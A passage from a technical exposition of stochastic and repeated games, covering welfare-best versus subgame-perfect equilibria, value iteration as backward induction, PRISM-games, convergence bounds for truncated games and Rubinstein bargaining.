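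Under backward induction with the welfare-best choice, both players choose D in the second round, whatever happened in the first. The first-round stage game is therefore the table above with 3 added to every entry. Adding a constant doesn't change either player's preferences, so the welfare-best equilibrium is again for both to play D, and the total payoffs are (6, 6).

A different plan does better. Both players start with C. In the second round, they both play D if both played C, and both play P otherwise. The second round is an equilibrium either way. In the first round, playing C gives a player 4 + 3 = 7 and switching to D gives 5 + 1 = 6, so neither switches. The plan is therefore subgame perfect. No subgame-perfect equilibrium has a larger combined payoff, because the second round must be an equilibrium, which gives the two players at most 6 combined, and the first round can give them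 at most 8.

The plan works because the players accept a worse equilibrium after a deviation. Switching to D gains a player 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round. The welfare-best rule removes this punishment. Even if the state recorded the first round's actions, the rule would solve each of the nine possible second rounds separately and choose D in all of them. A full search would have to keep all three equilibria for each of the nine second rounds, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 versions of the first-round stage game.

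If we remove P, D is the only equilibrium action. Both players then choose D in the second round whatever happened in the first, so the second round can't be used as a threat, and (6, 6) is the only subgame-perfect result. When a one-shot game has a single equilibrium and is repeated for any fixed number of rounds, the only subgame-perfect result is to play that equilibrium in every round.

With P available, a longer game makes the difference larger. Over ten rounds, the players can choose C nine times and then D once, with P for all the remaining rounds after any deviation. Each then gets 39, compared with 30 from the welfare-best choice in every round, and the average approaches 4 as the number of rounds grows. A weak punishment can also be enough if it can be repeated. If both playing P gave each player 2.5, one round of it would lower a deviator's payoff by only 0.5, less than the gain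 of 1, but two rounds would cancel the gain.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Under weak conditions, subgame-perfect play over enough rounds can approximate any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure against the others. The main condition is that each player has two one-shot equilibria with different payoffs, so that each can be threatened with the lower one. Here those payoffs are 3 and 1. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found the exact condition. Only one player needs two such payoffs at the start, provided that future rewards can keep that player to actions that create a threat against a second player, and so on until there is a threat against everyone.

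The (7, 7) plan may fail if the players can talk between rounds. After a deviation, both are supposed to play P and get 1, but both would prefer to play D and get 3, so they will probably skip the punishment. A player who expects this will deviate. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies which equilibria survive this possibility. In the twice-played game, (6, 6) does and (7, 7) does not, so making the welfare-best choice in each round happens to give the same result as renegotiation. The objection is weaker when the players are machines whose designer has fixed their strategies.

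*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) calls the state-by-state choice local optimality and contrasts it with choosing the best equilibrium from a fixed starting state. It classes the PRISM-games method as local. When PRISM-games reports a "social welfare" equilibrium of a game with several steps, the welfare is the best available in each stage game but may not be the best for the whole game.

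They also proved that there is no limit to how much the local choice can lose. In their example, player 1 in effect decides whether to enter a subgame with three equilibria, worth (0, 8), (0, 1.6) and (5, 2). Staying out gives (1, 1 + φ), where φ can be any negative number. The local choice in the subgame is (0, 8), because its sum of 8 is the largest. Player 1 then stays out to get 1 instead of 0, and the sum is 2 + φ. If φ is −100, the sum is −98, although in another subgame-perfect equilibrium player 1 enters and the sum is 7. No single strategy profile is therefore welfare-best both from the start and in the subgame.

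To find the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs from the start, Yan and colleagues unfold the game into its tree and treat all the choices as one optimisation problem. The unknowns are each player's action probabilities and expected payoff at every history. A solver maximises the sum of payoffs at the start, subject to the constraints that, at every history, the payoffs match the probabilities and no action would do better than the mixture. Our twice-played game has ten histories at which the players choose, one in the first round and nine in the second, which makes 80 unknowns. With ten rounds there would be about 3.5 billion.

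For larger games, the paper proposes frozen subgame improvement, which takes less computation. It starts with any equilibrium that backward induction finds, picks one history, keeps everything off that path fixed, and solves the smaller problem along the path. Repeating this never lowers the sum of payoffs, but it can stop short of the best equilibrium. If it starts from (6, 6) in the twice-played game, each step can change the response to only one first-round outcome. Punishing player 1's deviation to D doesn't raise the sum while player 2's deviation goes unpunished, so no single step improves on 12.

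The improvement was modest in a test with two cars looking for parking on a five-by-four grid. Each move reduced a car's payoff by 1, and one car could earn a bonus of 5.5 by passing through a marked cell. With Nash equilibria, the local choice gave a total of −5.0 and the improved choice −4.5. In a version with less time, where the cars could coordinate, the local choice sent the first car to the nearest space and the second after the bonus, and the second ran out of time to park. The improved strategies got both cars parked, with a higher total than the local choice's −2.5.

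### What the stage games cost

To choose the welfare-best equilibrium of a stage game, a program has to find all the equilibria, or at least all the different payoffs they give. This is difficult because there can be many possible supports to search. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it plays with positive probability. A player with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, so two such players have (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs. The solver that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use finds an equilibrium, adds a constraint that rules out its supports, and repeats the search until it finds no more.

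They timed this on one-shot games from a standard generator, with a limit of two hours per game. The table shows how long Yices, the faster of their two solvers, took to find the equilibrium payoffs with the highest welfare, followed by the number of equilibria it found on the way.

| Actions per player | Pairs of supports | Covariant games | Dispersion games | Majority voting games | Random games |
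|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 225 | 0.04 s, 3 | 0.05 s, 51 | 0.05 s, 15 | 0.04 s, 3 |
| 8 | 65,025 | 0.3 s, 13 | 1.8 s, 6,051 | 0.5 s, 433 | 0.4 s, 13 |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 8.3 s, 15 | 6,368 s, 523,251 | 9.9 s, 3,585 | 45.6 s, 27 |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 765 s, 103 | not reported | 533 s, 61,441 | 2,370 s, 81 |

In each of the three types of game with times for both 8 and 16 actions, the games with 16 actions took more than a thousand times as long. The other solver, Z3, was slower in almost every case and ran out of time on the dispersion games with 12 actions and the random games with 16.

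The number of equilibria explains only part of this. Random games with 16 actions had 81 equilibria and took over four times as long as majority voting games with 61,441 equilibria. The number matters most clearly in dispersion games. In these games the players do well by choosing different actions, so any two mixtures that share no action form an equilibrium. With 12 actions, 523,250 pairs of supports have no action in common, and in the one remaining equilibrium both players mix over all the actions. The solver took more than an hour and a half, mostly to list equilibria that give the same payoffs.

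Removing actions that no equilibrium can use first helps, and PRISM-games does this where it can. The tool can't safely remove an action merely because another is never worse and sometimes better, since the welfare-best equilibrium may use the removed action.

These times are for a single stage game, and the full computation solves one for each state and step. The method is practical because real models tend to offer few actions at a time. In the case study with two robots on a grid, neither robot ever has more than three actions, so each stage game has at most 49 pairs of supports. Models with over 3 million states took less than two hours, most of it spent on stage games. On a 24 by 24 grid, which has about 330,000 states, it took about four minutes to find the highest probability one robot can guarantee of reaching its goal within 24 steps. That problem was zero-sum, so each stage game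 needed only a linear program.

Games with three or more players are even harder. With two players, finding an equilibrium is a linear problem once the supports are fixed, because the expected payoff of each action depends only on the other player's probabilities. With three or more, it depends on products of the opponents' probabilities, so the problem is nonlinear. Kwiatkowska and colleagues go through the supports one at a time and solve this problem for each.

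### Letting the players coordinate

Using correlated equilibrium instead avoids much of this difficulty. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device draws a joint action and recommends to each player their own part of it, and no player gains by doing something else. A traffic light is the usual example. At the doorway with two steps left, a fair coin could decide which robot goes first. Each robot would obey for the same reasons as in the equilibria without a coin, and would get through in time with probability 0.875.

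The 2022 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes three cars at a junction, where the second car's path crosses the paths of the other two. In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, the second car always yields, and the payoffs are (5, −5, 5). In the fairest correlated equilibrium, a coin flip determines whether the second car yields or the other two do, and every car gets 0 on average. Without a common signal, each car gets less than −9 in the fairest equilibrium, because they all yield nearly all the time.

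Finding a welfare-best correlated equilibrium takes one linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and its constraints ensure that no player gains by replacing one recommended action with another. For two players with 16 actions each, the program has 256 unknowns and 737 constraints, whereas a search for Nash equilibria by support enumeration has 4.3 billion pairs of supports to consider. In practice the speedup depends on the size of the stage games. On their largest model of two aircraft avoiding a collision, Yan and colleagues needed 5.8 seconds for correlated equilibria and 26.7 for Nash equilibria. On the parking problem, correlated equilibria took longer, 4.9 seconds against 1.4.

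Correlation requires a signal that reaches the players at every step, which separate machines may not have. Correlation also doesn't remove the problem with local choices, since Yan and colleagues' example of unlimited loss applies to correlated equilibria too.

### Where hidden information stops the method

When players move simultaneously, none of them knows what the others are choosing. The stage game can handle this because the uncertainty lasts only one step. Everyone then sees the joint action and the new state, so a new subgame starts there, and its value doesn't depend on how play reached that state.

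Solving each state separately doesn't work if players can't see the state. Suppose only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands, and player 2 wins 1 by guessing the result. State by state, player 2 would guess heads after heads and tails after tails, and each state would be worth 1. But player 2 can't tell the states apart and must make the same guess in both, so the game is worth 1/2. If player 1 makes a visible move before the guess, player 2's best guess depends on how likely player 1 is to make that move after heads and after tails. Backward induction hasn't solved that earlier step yet, so it can't solve the last decision first.

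The guessing game also has no subgame smaller than itself, so its subgame-perfect equilibria are simply its Nash equilibria, as Benoît and Krishna (1996) note for such games in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*. Selten's stricter notion of perfection applies to these games, but it doesn't restore the step-by-step computation.

Sensors make hidden information common in engineering. In the aircraft model of Yan and colleagues, neural networks use the relative altitude, the climb rates and the time left to choose one of nine advisories for each pilot. An advisory alone reveals only part of the state. But to compute equilibria, Yan and colleagues assume that every player bases decisions on the full state, and they leave partial observation to future work.

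## Value iteration as backward induction on a game cut off after n steps

Value iteration runs the stage-game computation even when the real game has no deadline. It starts with every state's value at 0, then repeats two steps for as many rounds as the user wants: it solves every state's stage game using the current values, and it replaces those values with the new ones. After n rounds, each state's value equals the one backward induction gives for the n-step truncated game starting there.

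Let V(s, n) be the list of players' values at state s after round n. V(s, 0) is 0 for every player, because players earn nothing in a game with no moves left. Round 1 therefore solves the one-step game, which is a single joint move with nothing after it. In round 2, each entry of the stage game at s is an immediate reward plus the average of V(s′, 1) over the possible next states s′. The two-step game from s is one joint move followed by a one-step game from s′, which round 1 has already solved. In the same way, the n-step game is one joint move followed by an (n − 1)-step game, so if round n − 1 solves the (n − 1)-step game from every state, round n solves the n-step game from every state.

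In a small zero-sum game, two players each pick left or right at the same time. If they match, player 1 earns 1 from player 2 and play ends. If they differ, play continues with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends with no payment. If continuing is worth v to player 1, the stage game has 1 in the two matching cells and v/2 in the other two. Both players do best by tossing a fair coin, so the new value is (1 + v/2)/2 = 1/2 + v/4. Starting from 0, the rounds give 0.5, 0.625, 0.65625 and so on towards 2/3, the only number that the formula leaves unchanged.

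We can check the third value against the three-step game. The players match at the first step with probability 1/2. They reach the second step with probability 1/4 and match there half the time, which adds 1/8. They reach the third with probability 1/16, which adds 1/32. The total is 0.65625.

The table shows which round solves which step, with the worth of differing in brackets.

| Truncated game | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Value |
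|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | round 1 (0) | | | 0.5 |
| 2 steps | round 2 (0.25) | round 1 (0) | | 0.625 |
| 3 steps | round 3 (0.3125) | round 2 (0.25) | round 1 (0) | 0.65625 |

Round 1 of value iteration always solves the last step. Each further round adds a step to the front of the game, so the solutions already found apply one step later.

In the full game tree, the same state can come up many times with the same number of steps left. The rest of the game is identical each time, so value iteration solves it once and reuses the answer. On the 81-state grid, 100 rounds require solving 8,100 stage games, whereas a tree with only two possible next states at each step would have about 10³⁰ leaves. Reusing answers excludes some equilibria, such as the (7, 7) plan in the twice-played game, because players have to behave the same way whenever the state and the time left are the same.

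The starting values do not have to be zero. If the program starts from 10 in the matching game, it solves truncated games in which player 1 receives 10 if play is still going at the cut-off. The values are 3, 1.25, 0.8125 and 0.703, which also approach 2/3. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) gives the procedure with arbitrary starting values and with the rule for selecting an equilibrium as an input. With any such rule, each round is one step of backward induction.

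### Why the values settle when interests are opposed

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, proved that the values converge in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. He assumed that every step has some chance of ending the game, whatever the players choose (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Let q be the smallest such chance and M the largest absolute value of any reward. In the matching game, M is 1 and q is 1/2, because play ends half the time when the players' choices differ and always ends when they match.

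The proof starts from a fact about one-shot zero-sum games. If no entry of the payoff table changes by more than d, the value changes by at most d, because each player can keep using the mixture that was best for the old table and do at most d worse than the old value.

Suppose we run one round from each of two lists of starting values, and let D be the largest gap between the lists at any state. The immediate rewards are the same in both runs, so the stage games differ only in the value of future play. Play continues with probability at most 1 − q, so the entries of the stage games differ by at most (1 − q)D, and so do the new values. This makes the round a contraction, an operation that shrinks every gap by at least a fixed factor. In the matching game, the starting values 0 and 10 become 0.5 and 3, so the gap falls from 10 to 2.5. The proof guarantees only that the gap halves, but it falls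 to a quarter because players who toss coins also match half the time.

Therefore exactly one list of values stays the same from one round to the next. If there were two, a round would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible. Value iteration approaches this list from any starting point.

The list also gives the values of the infinite game. Suppose player 1 follows the best plan for n steps and then plays anything. The game is still going after n steps with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ, and from then on the expected rewards add up to at most M + (1 − q)M + (1 − q)²M + …, which is M/q. Player 1 therefore guarantees at least the n-step value minus (1 − q)ⁿM/q, and by the same argument player 2 can hold player 1 to at most the n-step value plus (1 − q)ⁿM/q. For the matching game after ten rounds, this margin is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, and the actual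 error is less than a millionth.

The last part of the proof shows that stationary strategies are enough. In the argument given in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021), the game stops after n steps, and player 1 then receives a bonus equal to the infinite game's value at the state play has reached. With this bonus, each state's stage game is the same however many steps are left, so player 1 can always use the same mixture in that state and still guarantee the full value. Player 1 receives the bonus only if play lasts n steps, which has probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ, so the loss from removing it goes to zero as n grows. The same stationary strategy is therefore optimal in the infinite game. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Shapley's paper contains the first proof that such games have a stationary equilibrium.

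A computer stops value iteration after finitely many iterations, so the computed values are slightly wrong. *Discounted Stochastic Games* proves a theorem that bounds the resulting loss when the game discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, which has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ of stopping after each step. Payoffs are scaled so that earning 1 at every step is worth 1 in total. If a stationary strategy is within ε of optimal in every stage game built from the true values, it is within ε/(1 − γ) of optimal in the infinite game, because it loses at most ε at the first step, γε at the second, γ²ε at the third, and so on. If the computed values are within d of the true ones, the strategy from the last iteration is within 2d of optimal in every true stage game, and therefore within 2d/(1 − γ) of optimal in the infinite game. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.001, this bound is 0.02.

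A program also has to decide when to stop. With a known q, the remaining error is at most (1 − q)/q times the largest change in the last round. Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead stop PRISM-games when the largest relative change between rounds is small, and they warn that this does not guarantee any particular accuracy. Suppose a robot reaches its goal with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It will certainly arrive eventually, so the true value is 1. A program that stops when the value changes by less than 0.1% would stop after about 700 rounds, with a value of about 0.5. Here q is 0.001, so the error bound is 999 times the last change, or about 0.5.

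Shapley's argument does not extend to players whose interests are only partly opposed. In their games, as in the investment game, a tiny change in the table can cause a large change in the equilibrium payoffs, so the fact about one-shot games that the proof relies on no longer holds. Greenwald and colleagues found such games in which value iteration cycles for ever.

### What the rounds prove when each player has their own goal

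The n-step result still holds in these games because backward induction does not require opposed interests. In Lemma 6 of their 2020 paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that the strategy profile from n rounds of value iteration is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the tree that starts in any given state, runs for n steps and stops. Their three-line proof is that each round solves the stage games, n rounds amount to backward induction on the tree, and backward induction returns a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The last step uses the one-deviation principle, which applies because the tree is finite.

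The payoffs in this tree can include more than what the players earn within n steps. Once one player's result is settled, PRISM-games switches to a planning problem in which both players help the player whose result is still open. If the goals have no deadline, neither does this problem, and the program uses its value in the stage games even when only one step is left. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore define an adjusted objective. When the payoffs are arrival probabilities, a player who arrives first scores 1, and the other scores the highest probability of eventually arriving from that point with the first player's help. If nobody arrives within n steps, both score 0. When the payoffs are rewards, each player adds up rewards until someone arrives, and a player who has not yet arrived also gets the best expected total from then on.

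The adjustment changes what each robot should do at the doorway, where a robot that goes alone gets through with probability 0.9. If there is no deadline, then once one robot is through, the other can keep trying until it succeeds, so its inserted value is 1. With one step left, if one robot goes and the other waits, both score 0.9 under the adjusted objective. If both go, a robot gets through with probability 0.4, so both score 0.4.

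| Steps left | Equilibrium with a real deadline | Payoffs | Equilibrium with the adjusted objective | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both go | 0.2, 0.2 | one goes, one waits | 0.9, 0.9 |
| 2 | robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits | 0.92, 0.83 | one goes, one waits | 0.99, 0.99 |
| 3 | robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits | 0.992, 0.974 | one goes, one waits | 0.999, 0.999 |

Lemma 6 is true for the adjusted objective. If the payoffs counted only arrivals within n steps, it would be false for the profile in which one robot waits, because with a real deadline and one step left, both robots should go. As long as the players help each other once one result is settled, a player's adjusted payoff under any strategy profile is at least what the player earns within n steps and at most what the player earns in the infinite game. For example, suppose robot 1 always goes and robot 2 waits until robot 1 is through.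 With n = 1, robot 2 earns 0 within one step, has an adjusted payoff of 0.9, and earns 1 in the infinite game.

With arrival probabilities as payoffs, the proof of Lemma 6 works for every n without assuming that the game eventually ends. Kwiatkowska and colleagues do need such a stopping condition for their results about the infinite game. In their paper on three or more players, they prove the same lemma for any number of objectives.

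Lemma 6 also calls the profile welfare-best, but its proof establishes only what Yan and colleagues call local optimality, so another equilibrium of the same tree may have a larger sum of payoffs. This does not affect the lemma's claim of subgame perfection. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) notes that people who want only a Nash equilibrium of such a game usually compute it by backward induction too, which gives them a subgame-perfect one.

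### Three strategies from one computation

People often call the result of value iteration "the synthesised strategy", which could mean three different things. The difference shows up in a variant of the matching game where matching on left still pays 1 but matching on right pays 2. The players' best mixture depends on how many steps are left. Player 1 should pick left with probability 2/3 with one step left, 5/7 (about 0.714) with two, and 67/92 (about 0.728) with three. The corresponding values are 0.667, 0.810 and 0.838, and the value of the infinite game is 0.845.

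The time-indexed plan for three steps uses these mixtures in the reverse of the order in which they were computed, with 0.728 at the first step, 0.714 at the second and 0.667 at the third. Lemma 6 covers this kind of strategy. The plan is optimal in the three-step game, but a strategy that doesn't depend on the step number would not be. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) describes this as typical of games with a fixed number of steps.

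The time-indexed plan is not yet a strategy for the infinite game, because it has no instructions for step 4 onwards. Player 1 could continue by starting the plan again, using the last mixture, or doing something else. If player 1 keeps picking left with probability 2/3 from step 4 onwards, the extended plan guarantees 0.841 in the infinite game. Every n-step plan has infinitely many extensions, and Lemma 6 does not distinguish between them, because they all give the same payoffs in the tree.

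The last-iteration strategy keeps only the mixture from round 3 and uses it at every step, so player 1 picks left with probability 0.728 each time. In this game it guarantees 0.843, slightly more than the extended plan. If both players use their last-iteration strategies, player 1 could gain 0.0094 by always picking right, and player 2 could gain about 0.003 by always picking left, so this pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium of the infinite game with ε below 0.01.

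PRISM-games returns the time-indexed plan only for goals with a deadline. For goals without one, it returns the last-iteration strategy, which keeps only the choices from the final round. When each player has their own goal, the tool adds the bit of memory the players need to switch to helping whoever has not finished. The returned strategy therefore differs from the one in Lemma 6, although the same computation produces both.

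A game can also mix the two kinds of goal. One robot may have to arrive within 10 steps while the other has no deadline. Kwiatkowska and colleagues handle this by adding a step counter to the state. The counter runs from 0 to 11 and then stays at 11, so the 81 positions on the small grid become 972 states. A strategy that depends only on the enlarged state can still act differently at different times until the counter stops. The same problem then returns, because the game continues without a deadline and the tool again uses the choices from its final round.

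Kwiatkowska and colleagues use separate symbols for the profile on the n-step tree and the one they synthesise for the infinite game. They connect the two by arguing that, for large n, both prescribe the same choices for enough steps that their payoffs are close. This does not follow from Lemma 6, because the choices may not converge even when the values do. At the doorway with the adjusted objective, for example, the payoffs are the same whichever robot goes first, so a program that broke the tie differently in odd and even rounds would produce the same values and a plan in which the robots keep swapping roles.

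## When an equilibrium of the cut-off game is nearly an equilibrium of the infinite game

When the robots follow a 100-step plan in the infinite game, one of them may gain from a deviation whose benefit comes only at step 101 or later. How much a player can gain depends on how much the payoff can still change after the cut-off.

### The basic bound

Let Uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff in the infinite game under profile σ, and let Uᵢᵀ(σ) be the payoff in the game truncated after T steps. Suppose these differ by at most d, for every player and every profile. Take an equilibrium σ of the truncated game and let the players do anything at all after step T. If player i switches to another strategy, which turns the profile into σ′, three comparisons limit the gain:

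- Uᵢ(σ′) ≤ Uᵢᵀ(σ′) + d, because the cut-off changes no payoff by more than d;
- Uᵢᵀ(σ′) ≤ Uᵢᵀ(σ), because σ is an equilibrium of the truncated game;
- Uᵢᵀ(σ) ≤ Uᵢ(σ) + d, again because of the cut-off.

Together, these comparisons give Uᵢ(σ′) ≤ Uᵢ(σ) + 2d, so σ is a 2d-equilibrium of the infinite game. If rewards are never negative, extra steps cannot lower a payoff, so the third comparison holds without the d and σ is a d-equilibrium.

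The argument works for any number of players, whatever their interests and whichever equilibrium the program picked in each stage game. It doesn't require comparing one round's values with the next, so it also covers games in which the values from value iteration cycle forever.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a player can collect at most 0.9ᵀ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 × 0.9ᵀ after step T, so we can use this as d. At T = 66 it is 0.0096, so 66 steps are enough for ε = 0.01. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the bound doubles and we need 73 steps. The horizon grows quickly as players become more patient. For rewards between 0 and 1 and the same ε, a discount factor of 0.99 requires 917 steps and one of 0.999 requires 11,508.

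A one-player game shows that the bound can be exact. At each step the player earns 1 for pressing a button and 0 otherwise. Pressing it every time is optimal in the game truncated to 66 steps. If we extend this plan so that the player never presses the button again, the player loses exactly 10 × 0.9⁶⁶. A better extension would lose less, but the truncated game contains no information about which extensions are good.

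### Games that settle by chance

Without discounting, the size of d depends on how likely play is to be undecided at the cut-off. Suppose that from every state, and whatever the players do, an objective is settled within k steps with probability at least p. The T steps contain ⌊T/k⌋ complete blocks of k steps. Each block leaves the objective open with probability at most 1 − p, whatever happened in earlier blocks, so the probability that it is still open after T steps is at most (1 − p)^⌊T/k⌋. If the payoff is the probability of reaching a goal, this bound can serve as d. With k = 10 and p = 0.3, the bound after 130 steps is 0.7¹³, or about 0.0097.

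If the payoff is a total reward, an objective that is still open can bring in many more rewards. The expected number of steps left is at most k + k(1 − p) + k(1 − p)² + …, which is k/p. With rewards of at most M per step, d is therefore at most (1 − p)^⌊T/k⌋ × kM/p. In the same example with M = 1, the horizon for ε = 0.01 rises from 130 steps to 230. With k = 1, p = 0.1 and M = 1, the bound is 10 × 0.9ᵀ, the same as for discounting at 0.9.

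Kwiatkowska and colleagues state the stopping condition as two assumptions, one for each kind of objective. Both must hold from every state under every profile. Assumption 2 covers goals such as reaching a target without crashing first, and requires that play with probability 1 either reaches the target or breaks the rule about what may happen on the way. Assumption 3 covers rewards that a player collects until reaching a target, and requires that play reaches the target with probability 1. Standard graph algorithms can check both. The assumptions are weaker than requiring the whole game to end, because play may continue after the objectives are settled.

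They still exclude some simple games. If a player only wants to arrive and nothing can go wrong on the way, Assumption 2 requires that the player is certain to arrive whatever anyone does, which leaves nothing to decide. The doorway game without a deadline does not satisfy it, because two robots that both wait for ever never get through. No d below 1 works for any T, since the robots could wait for T steps and then start moving. Yet it is an exact equilibrium of the infinite game for one robot to go first and the other to wait, because both robots are then certain to arrive. The stopping condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. If the passage may also collapse at each step with probability 0.02, the game satisfies the condition with k = 1 and p = 0.02, and 228 steps bring d below 0.01.

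Assumptions 2 and 3 are stated only in terms of probability 1, but the bound needs a specific k and p, which exist because there are finitely many states. Let Z₀ be the set of undecided states, and let Zₙ be the set of states from which the players, acting together, could be certain to keep the objective open for n steps. Each set contains the next. If two consecutive sets were equal and not empty, the players could stay inside that set forever, contrary to the assumption. The sets therefore shrink at each step until they are empty, so if there are m undecided states, Zₘ is empty. From every state, whatever the players do, the objective is then settled within m steps with probability at least qᵐ, where q is the smallest positive transition probability.

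This guarantee can be extremely weak. With 81 undecided states and q = 0.01, qᵐ is 10⁻¹⁶². A program can get a far better bound by computing, for each state, the highest probability with which all the players together could keep the objective open for T steps. This takes one maximization per state and round and doesn't require finding any equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove only that a long enough horizon exists, without giving its length.

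The bound also holds for the adjusted payoffs that PRISM-games uses. These are never below the T-step payoffs, so a deviator's payoff in the infinite game exceeds the adjusted one by at most d. They are also never above the infinite game's payoffs if both players help whoever has not finished. The time-indexed plan, followed by that help, is therefore a d-equilibrium when rewards are never negative. The theorem of Kwiatkowska and colleagues concerns the last-iteration strategy, which needs a separate argument.

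### Gains measured later in the game

So far we have measured gains from the start of play, but subgame perfection also requires the plan to be good from later points, where the bound gets worse. After t steps, a T-step plan has only T − t steps left, so the possible gain is that of a game cut off after that many steps. The table shows this for the 66-step plan with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1.

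| Steps already played | Bound on the gain, valued at that moment | The same bound, valued at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| 22 | 0.097 | 0.0096 |
| 44 | 0.98 | 0.0096 |
| 60 | 5.3 | 0.0096 |
| 66 | 10 | 0.0096 |

By step 66 the bound is 10, the most anyone can earn in the whole game, so it rules nothing out. From the start, the same gain looks small only because it is far in the future.

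Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, distinguish these two ways of measuring. Roy Radner's "ex ante" version of a perfect ε-equilibrium measures the gain from a deviation as valued at the start of the game. The contemporaneous version measures it as valued at the moment of deviating, and is stricter. Any subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game with nearly the same payoffs. The 66-step plan meets Radner's requirement for ε = 0.01 but may fail the stricter one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' definition of a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium is also strict, because it limits the gain from deviating at each state to ε, as valued at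 that state.

We can delay the problem by solving more steps than the players will use. If a program solves 1,066 steps and the robots follow the plan only for the first 1,000, at least 66 planned steps remain at every choice, so no deviation during those 1,000 steps gains more than 0.0096, even when we value the gain at the step where the deviation occurs. The program gives no plan after step 1,066.

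The same is true of games that settle by chance. Suppose the robots follow a 228-step plan and their passage collapses with probability 0.02 at each step. If both are still outside after 218 steps, the bound for the remaining ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The chance of getting that far is at most 0.98²¹⁸, or about 0.012, so the danger matters little at the start.

### A theorem in both directions

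The bound shows that equilibria of long truncated games are near-equilibria of the infinite game, but not whether every equilibrium of the infinite game can be found through truncated games. *Subgame-perfect equilibria of finite- and infinite-horizon games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1983) answers this question for games that are continuous at infinity. In such a game, for every δ > 0 there is a step T such that any two plays that agree up to step T give each player payoffs within δ of each other. Discounted games with bounded rewards have this property.

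Fudenberg and Levine showed that the subgame-perfect equilibria of the infinite game are the limits of subgame-perfect ε-equilibria of truncated games, as the cut-off moves later and ε shrinks to zero. With finitely many actions, a sequence of profiles converges if, after every finite history, the probability of each action converges. These ε-equilibria follow Radner's definition, which values gains from deviating as of the start of the game.

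In one direction, we start with an equilibrium σ of the infinite game and cut it off after T steps. Every deviation in the cut-off game is also available in the infinite game, where it gains nothing. Cutting the game off changes each payoff by at most d, so the shortened σ is a 2d-equilibrium of the cut-off game. The same holds in every subgame when we value payoffs from the start. As T grows, d goes to zero and the shortened profiles converge to σ.

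For the other direction, suppose that profiles σ₁, σ₂, … are ε-equilibria of longer and longer truncated games, with ε going to zero, and that they converge to σ. If σ were not subgame perfect, some player could gain g > 0 by deviating in some subgame. Choose a step so late that nothing after it changes any payoff by more than g/8. Only finitely many histories come before that step, so for large n the choices in σₙ are close to those in σ after all of them. The same deviation then gains at least g/4 against σₙ in its truncated game, which is impossible once ε is below g/4.

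The subgame in this argument stays fixed while the cut-off moves away from it, so the weak guarantees near the cut-off do not affect the limit.

The proof also implies that the infinite game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Backward induction finds an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium of every truncated game. These equilibria may not converge as the horizon grows. For example, the choice at step 1 may alternate between odd and even horizons. We can select horizons for which the choices at step 1 converge, then select among those so that the choices at step 2 also converge, and so on. The limit is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinite game. He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, credit this existence result to Fudenberg and Levine. They point out that it can fail without continuity at infinity, as a counterexample by Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille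 shows.

Games that settle by chance do not quite fit the definition, because two plays can match for a million steps and then end very differently, as when a robot reaches its goal in one and crashes in the other. Such long plays are very unlikely, though, so expected payoffs still converge at the same rate for all strategy profiles. The same proof works if we weight a gain in a later subgame by the probability of the chance events that lead to it.

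### Bargaining: one equilibrium in the limit

Two players divide a cake of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, player 2 proposes, and they keep alternating. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the cake by 0.9. Ariel Rubinstein analysed this bargaining game in 1982, in a version that can go on for ever.

Suppose that both players get nothing if they have not agreed after T rounds. With one round left, the proposer keeps everything, because the other player can only accept or get nothing. With two rounds left, the responder can reject and keep the whole cake in the next round, which is worth 0.9 now, so the proposer has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1. In general, if x(T) is the proposer's share with T rounds left, then x(T) = 1 − 0.9 x(T − 1), which gives

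x(T) = (1 − (−0.9)ᵀ)/1.9.

| Rounds before the cut-off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 21 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's share | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.181 | 0.343 | 0.462 | 0.584 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

The cut-off favours whoever makes the last proposal, which is player 1 when T is odd and player 2 when T is even. Its effect on the first proposal shrinks by a tenth with each additional round, so player 1's share approaches 1/1.9, or about 0.526.

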